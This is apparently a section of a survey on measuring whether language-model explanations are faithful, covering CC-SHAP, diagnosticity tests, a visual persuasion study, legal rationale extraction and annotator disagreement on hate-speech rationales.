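Parcalabescu and Frank make a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. A faithful explanation has to describe the process behind the answer, but most tests only change the input and compare the outputs. They therefore measure self-consistency, which is whether the model's outputs fit together. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Even if the answer and explanation always agree, entirely separate parameters might produce them. A model might also contradict itself while using the same parameters for both.

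They also criticise individual tests. In one, the right option is always "(A)", but a model may not recognise this pattern, and then its explanation can't be expected to mention it. Other tests plant a mistake in the model's written reasoning and count an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. This assumes the model needs the reasoning, but it may be able to answer from the question alone.

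Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. If val(S) is the probability of an output when the model sees only the tokens in S, the contribution of token j to that output is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ],

where N is the number of input tokens and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. This is the average effect of adding token j, over all the orders in which the tokens could appear.

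Suppose the barbecue comment had only two tokens, the swear word and "restaurant". The probability of "remove" is 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with the swear word alone, 0.7 with "restaurant" alone and 0.9 with both. The two contributions are then

φ(restaurant) = ½ [(0.7 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)] = 0.65

φ(swear word) = ½ [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.15.

"Restaurant" therefore accounts for 81% of the total and the swear word for 19%. If the shares for the explanation are 25% and 75%, the two profiles match poorly, with a cosine similarity (one measure of how alike they are) of 0.52. This comparison would detect a model that removes comments because they mention restaurants but gives the swear word as the reason.

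The number of token sets doubles with every extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample. For a 14-token question, they would need 29 sets instead of 16,384. CC-SHAP needs no specially written edits, but it hides parts of the input, so it shares the broken-text problem of deletion tests. Parcalabescu and Frank call it a measure of self-consistency too, though one that comes a little closer to the model's workings.

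### How often the tests disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and several earlier tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect nor rule out a relation between model size and self-consistency, whereas Siegel and colleagues, using correlational insertion tests, found higher scores for larger models. Whether larger models appear to give better explanations may therefore depend on the test.

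In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two automated faithfulness measures gave opposite verdicts on 48% of about 310 explanations for ECQA questions, averaged over four models. If each verdict were decided by a coin toss, they would disagree 50% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, 104 of 150 disagreements involved an explanation that passed the first measure and failed the second, so the first measure was more lenient.

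Disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Both could be right if they measure different things, but then neither should be called "faithfulness" without qualification.

### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is that a rationale makes a testable claim about the model's decision. If a rationale attributes a comment's removal to a swear word, it implies that the word made a difference. Deleting the word tests this directly, whichever parameters are involved. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* defends consistency checks on the grounds that a model shouldn't be able to make the same prediction without the words it named as important. A failed check therefore counts against the rationale, though a passed check doesn't prove it right.

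However, the results of such checks are hard to generalise. On sentiment classification, the most faithful explanations for Llama 2 were edits that reverse the label, while for Mistral they were lists of important words and for Falcon 40B they were redactions.

Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that human judgement can't provide a ground truth for checking the tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this problem by changing a fact stored in the model. For example, they might change one copy of a model so that it gives Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it gives London. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that names Berlin is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

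A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. If F is the measure and Z is a set of such pairs, its diagnosticity is

D = (number of pairs in Z where F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / |Z|,

and guessing would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four tasks, using one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. None of the measures was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one rewords the start of the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored above chance (0.5) in all eight comparisons, but the difference was significant in only five.

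For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did best, with scores from 0.345 to 0.898. Both extremes come from a task about analogies between countries and their cities, where the edits often seem to have failed. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on the analogies. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.466 and 0.560, at best slightly better than guessing.

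Simulatability scored at most 0.077 and the insertion test scored 0.000 throughout, but these scores exaggerate how badly the measures did because a tie counts as a failure. The insertion test gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Most of the explanations were prepared in advance, so presumably neither explanation in a pair mentioned the randomly inserted word and both got the same verdict. If every pair tied, giving half a point for a tie would raise the insertion test's score to 0.5.

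The choice between yes-or-no and graded scoring greatly affects another measure in the study, which replaces the model's reasoning with dots to see whether the answer changes. On fact checking with the Qwen model, the measure's diagnosticity was 0.008 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.824 with changes in probability. The study therefore supports CC-SHAP only weakly, gives good reason to prefer graded scores, and leaves the insertion test largely unevaluated.

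### The case against existing faithfulness tests

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that language models write about their own outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind such tests, and Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that language models violate all of them:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** A language model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input, so a single run settles little.
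- **A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar.** Removing a comma or changing capital letters can alter a language model's answer, so a changed label may have nothing to do with the evidence that a researcher removed.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.** A language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment after a researcher has deleted every word that expresses one. Strange edited text can also make it refuse to answer.

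Researchers can address much of this with better tests. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary when the input stays the same, and harmless edits show how sensitive the model is to small changes. The sentiment example is less of a problem than it seems, because if an explanation attributes the label to certain words and removing them doesn't change the label, the explanation is probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out. Redundant evidence remains a more serious problem, as in any deletion test.

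Herrewijnen and colleagues propose another criterion, actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. For example, a medical model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This use depends less on faithfulness, because the doctor can check the evidence independently. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so an auditor or a developer trying to fix a model still needs a faithfulness test.

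### Three measures applied to the same models

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* shows how measures can disagree. Its models receive an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and classify whether the image makes the message persuasive. Untrained models tended to treat any related object as proof. One model classified an image as persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive.

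The study compared four small models (4 to 7 billion parameters) in three conditions: without further training, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and after fine-tuning on rationales. Larger models had written those rationales after receiving the correct label. The study scored each of the small models' rationales yes or no on three measures.

GPT-5 read only the rationale and judged whether it supported the conclusion that the image was persuasive. Its judgements agreed almost perfectly with the majority of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.992).

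Whether the rationale fits the image was much harder to judge. GPT-5's kappa with the human majority was only 0.145. The researchers raised it to 0.418 by rewriting the instructions, adding five worked examples and switching to GPT-6 Astra.

On 300 new cases, people accepted 96.4% of the rationales that the improved judge accepted, about six percentage points more than the 90.3% they accepted overall. They agreed with only 20 of the judge's 53 rejections. The judge is therefore useful for finding rationales that are probably sound, but its rejections need checking.

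**Does the decision respond to edits of the cited evidence?** GPT-5 turned the rationale into an instruction for weakening the visual evidence behind the decision, and an image-editing model carried it out. If I is the original image, I′ the edited one, m the message and ŷ the original decision, the change is

Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m),

and the rationale scores 1 if Δ is above zero. Suppose a model calls an image persuasive with probability 0.80, citing a coffee machine. If the probability falls to 0.60 after the edit, Δ is log(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 and the rationale passes. A fall to 0.79 would also pass. Three annotators compared 180 pairs of original and edited images. They reached a majority verdict on 175, and in 131 of those (74.9%) the edit had changed the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction.

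The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images. The last two rows come from control experiments that edited the image at random, or visibly but without affecting its persuasiveness:

| | No training | Reward for correct answers | Fine-tuning on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5 | 65.8 | 74.5 |
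| Rationale fits the image | 61.5 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| Decision follows from the rationale | 90.3 | 91.8 | 99.1 |
| Decision responds to edits of cited evidence | 75.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Decision responds to random edits | 53.4 | 37.7 | 47.3 |
| Decision responds to irrelevant edits | 54.4 | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Fine-tuning on rationales improved the first three results, but editing the cited evidence changed the decisions less often than before training. The researchers suggest that the larger models' rationales listed many visual details, including unimportant ones, and that the smaller models learned to do the same.

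The trade-off looks smaller after accounting for the controls, because the models without fine-tuning were also more likely to respond to edits unrelated to the rationale. Their lead over the fine-tuned models is 9.4 points on the raw score, but only about 3 points after subtracting the response to random edits, and 2 after subtracting the response to irrelevant ones. Gemma accounts for much of this narrowing. Its raw score rose with fine-tuning, from 63.4 to 69.3, although the paper states that the untrained version scored highest for all four models. For the other three models, the untrained version still leads after subtraction.

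The results also depend on the image editor. With a different editor, Gemma's scores in the three conditions were almost equal, at 69.0, 67.3 and 70.9. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore reasonable for some models but weak as a general result.

Results from the models that learned from correct answers alone show that accuracy can't replace any of these measures. In one setting, the researchers counted 21 cases where the rationale contradicted the decision, such as when the model argued that an image was persuasive and then answered "no". The decision was still correct in 17 of them. It was also correct in 27 of 31 cases where the rationale didn't fit the image, including one where the model mistook a first-aid kit for a gift box.

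### Legal experts and extracted rationales

Deletion tests and human judgement can also give opposite results. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Its F1 score was 0.77. They extracted passages from the cases with two methods. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction when kept and disrupts it when removed. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and picks the one whose passages change the classifier's output most when masked.

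On normalised scores like Carton and colleagues', where higher is better, MaRC reached 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. MaRC's lead is unsurprising, since it optimises for almost exactly what these scores measure.

A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases, without the rest of the text, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert had selected passages from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. These selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183) but far more informative.

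The expert's verdict shows that the fragments can't justify a decision to anyone affected by it. They may still be faithful, because a classifier may depend on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer.

There is also some reason to doubt the faithfulness scores. When the classifier read only MaRC's passages, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, so the passages did not always reproduce its original labels. Random passages gave an F1 of 0.51, not far below MaRC's. Passages chosen by attention weights gave a much higher F1 of 0.73, although their normalised sufficiency was about the same as that of random passages. When Namazov and colleagues removed the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, reversing their order on the normalised scores.

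Three language models then judged the same 30 sets of passages, ten from each method and ten from the second expert. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the first expert on whether the passages were enough to establish a violation, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Adding examples of the expert's judgements lowered its kappa to 0.30. The same change raised Gemma 2's kappa on support from −0.23 to 0.15 but lowered Llama's from 0.29 to 0.12.

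The study's intervals are too wide to show which judge is best or whether examples help. The judges are also old models, so newer ones might do better. GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with people on persuasive images, but this doesn't show that newer models would do better here, because recognising which position a text supports is much easier than deciding whether it proves a violation. EviDial's judges also agreed with one another far more than their accuracy on edited interviews justified.

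### When people give different rationales

Comparing a model's rationale with human evidence assumes that people would choose roughly the same evidence. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Disagreeing Rationales*, using two hate speech datasets where annotators had highlighted the words behind their labels. HateXplain contains 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians with two annotators each. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlighted words (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level) was 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain. The average overlap between annotators' highlights (Jaccard similarity) was 0.35 and 0.67, respectively.

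In one English post about immigration, the first annotator marked six words and labelled the post hate speech. The second marked eight words, including "idiot", and labelled it merely offensive. Five of the nine words marked by either annotator were marked by both, an overlap of 0.56. A model that reproduced one annotator's rationale exactly would therefore score only 0.56 against the other's. The usual remedy keeps only the words that most annotators marked, but this hides the disagreement and can discard the word that explains a minority label.

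The choice of reference and score can also reverse a comparison between models. Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a classifier on the words that most annotators had marked, and another on the words that any annotator had marked. They compared the two on HateXplain using two scores meant to measure plausibility. The version trained on any annotator's words did much better on the score that requires at least 50% overlap with the human rationale (0.495 against 0.141), but much worse on the score for ranking human-marked words above the others (0.239 against 0.745).

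In Muscato and colleagues' results, models with good comprehensiveness also tended to have good sufficiency. The researchers call the strong negative correlation between the two scores a trade-off, but lower sufficiency is better, so the correlation indicates agreement. On HateBRXplain, for example, one model had the best result on both (comprehensiveness 0.454, sufficiency −0.036) and another had the worst on both (0.142 and 0.289).

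### What a high score establishes

In this table, a "high" score means a good one, including a low value for sufficiency:

| Family of tests | What a high score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human-marked evidence | The model cited passages that these annotators considered relevant | Whether the passages affected the label, and whether other passages would justify it equally well |
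| A verifier reads the rationale alone | A reader can infer the model's label from the rationale | Whether the rationale is true, and whether it reports what led to the label |
| Simulatability, REV and RORA | The rationale helps another model predict the label, with RORA discounting words that merely give it away | Whether the original model relied on the same information |
| A judge compares the rationale with the input | The rationale probably describes the input correctly | Whether the details it describes justify the label or affected it |
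| Deletion of cited passages | The model's output depends on the cited text under this way of deleting it | Whether broken text exaggerated the effect, and whether uncited text mattered as well |
| Insertion of new text | Rationales tend to mention the insertions that changed the label and omit the others | Whether they report causes that were already in the input, and whether they describe the effect correctly |
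| Noise, gradients, CC-SHAP and patching | The label and rationale respond to similar disturbances, or depend on similar words or parts of the network | Whether the rationale correctly describes how the model used them |
| Human ratings | These readers find the rationale convincing | Whether it is faithful, and whether better-informed readers would accept it |
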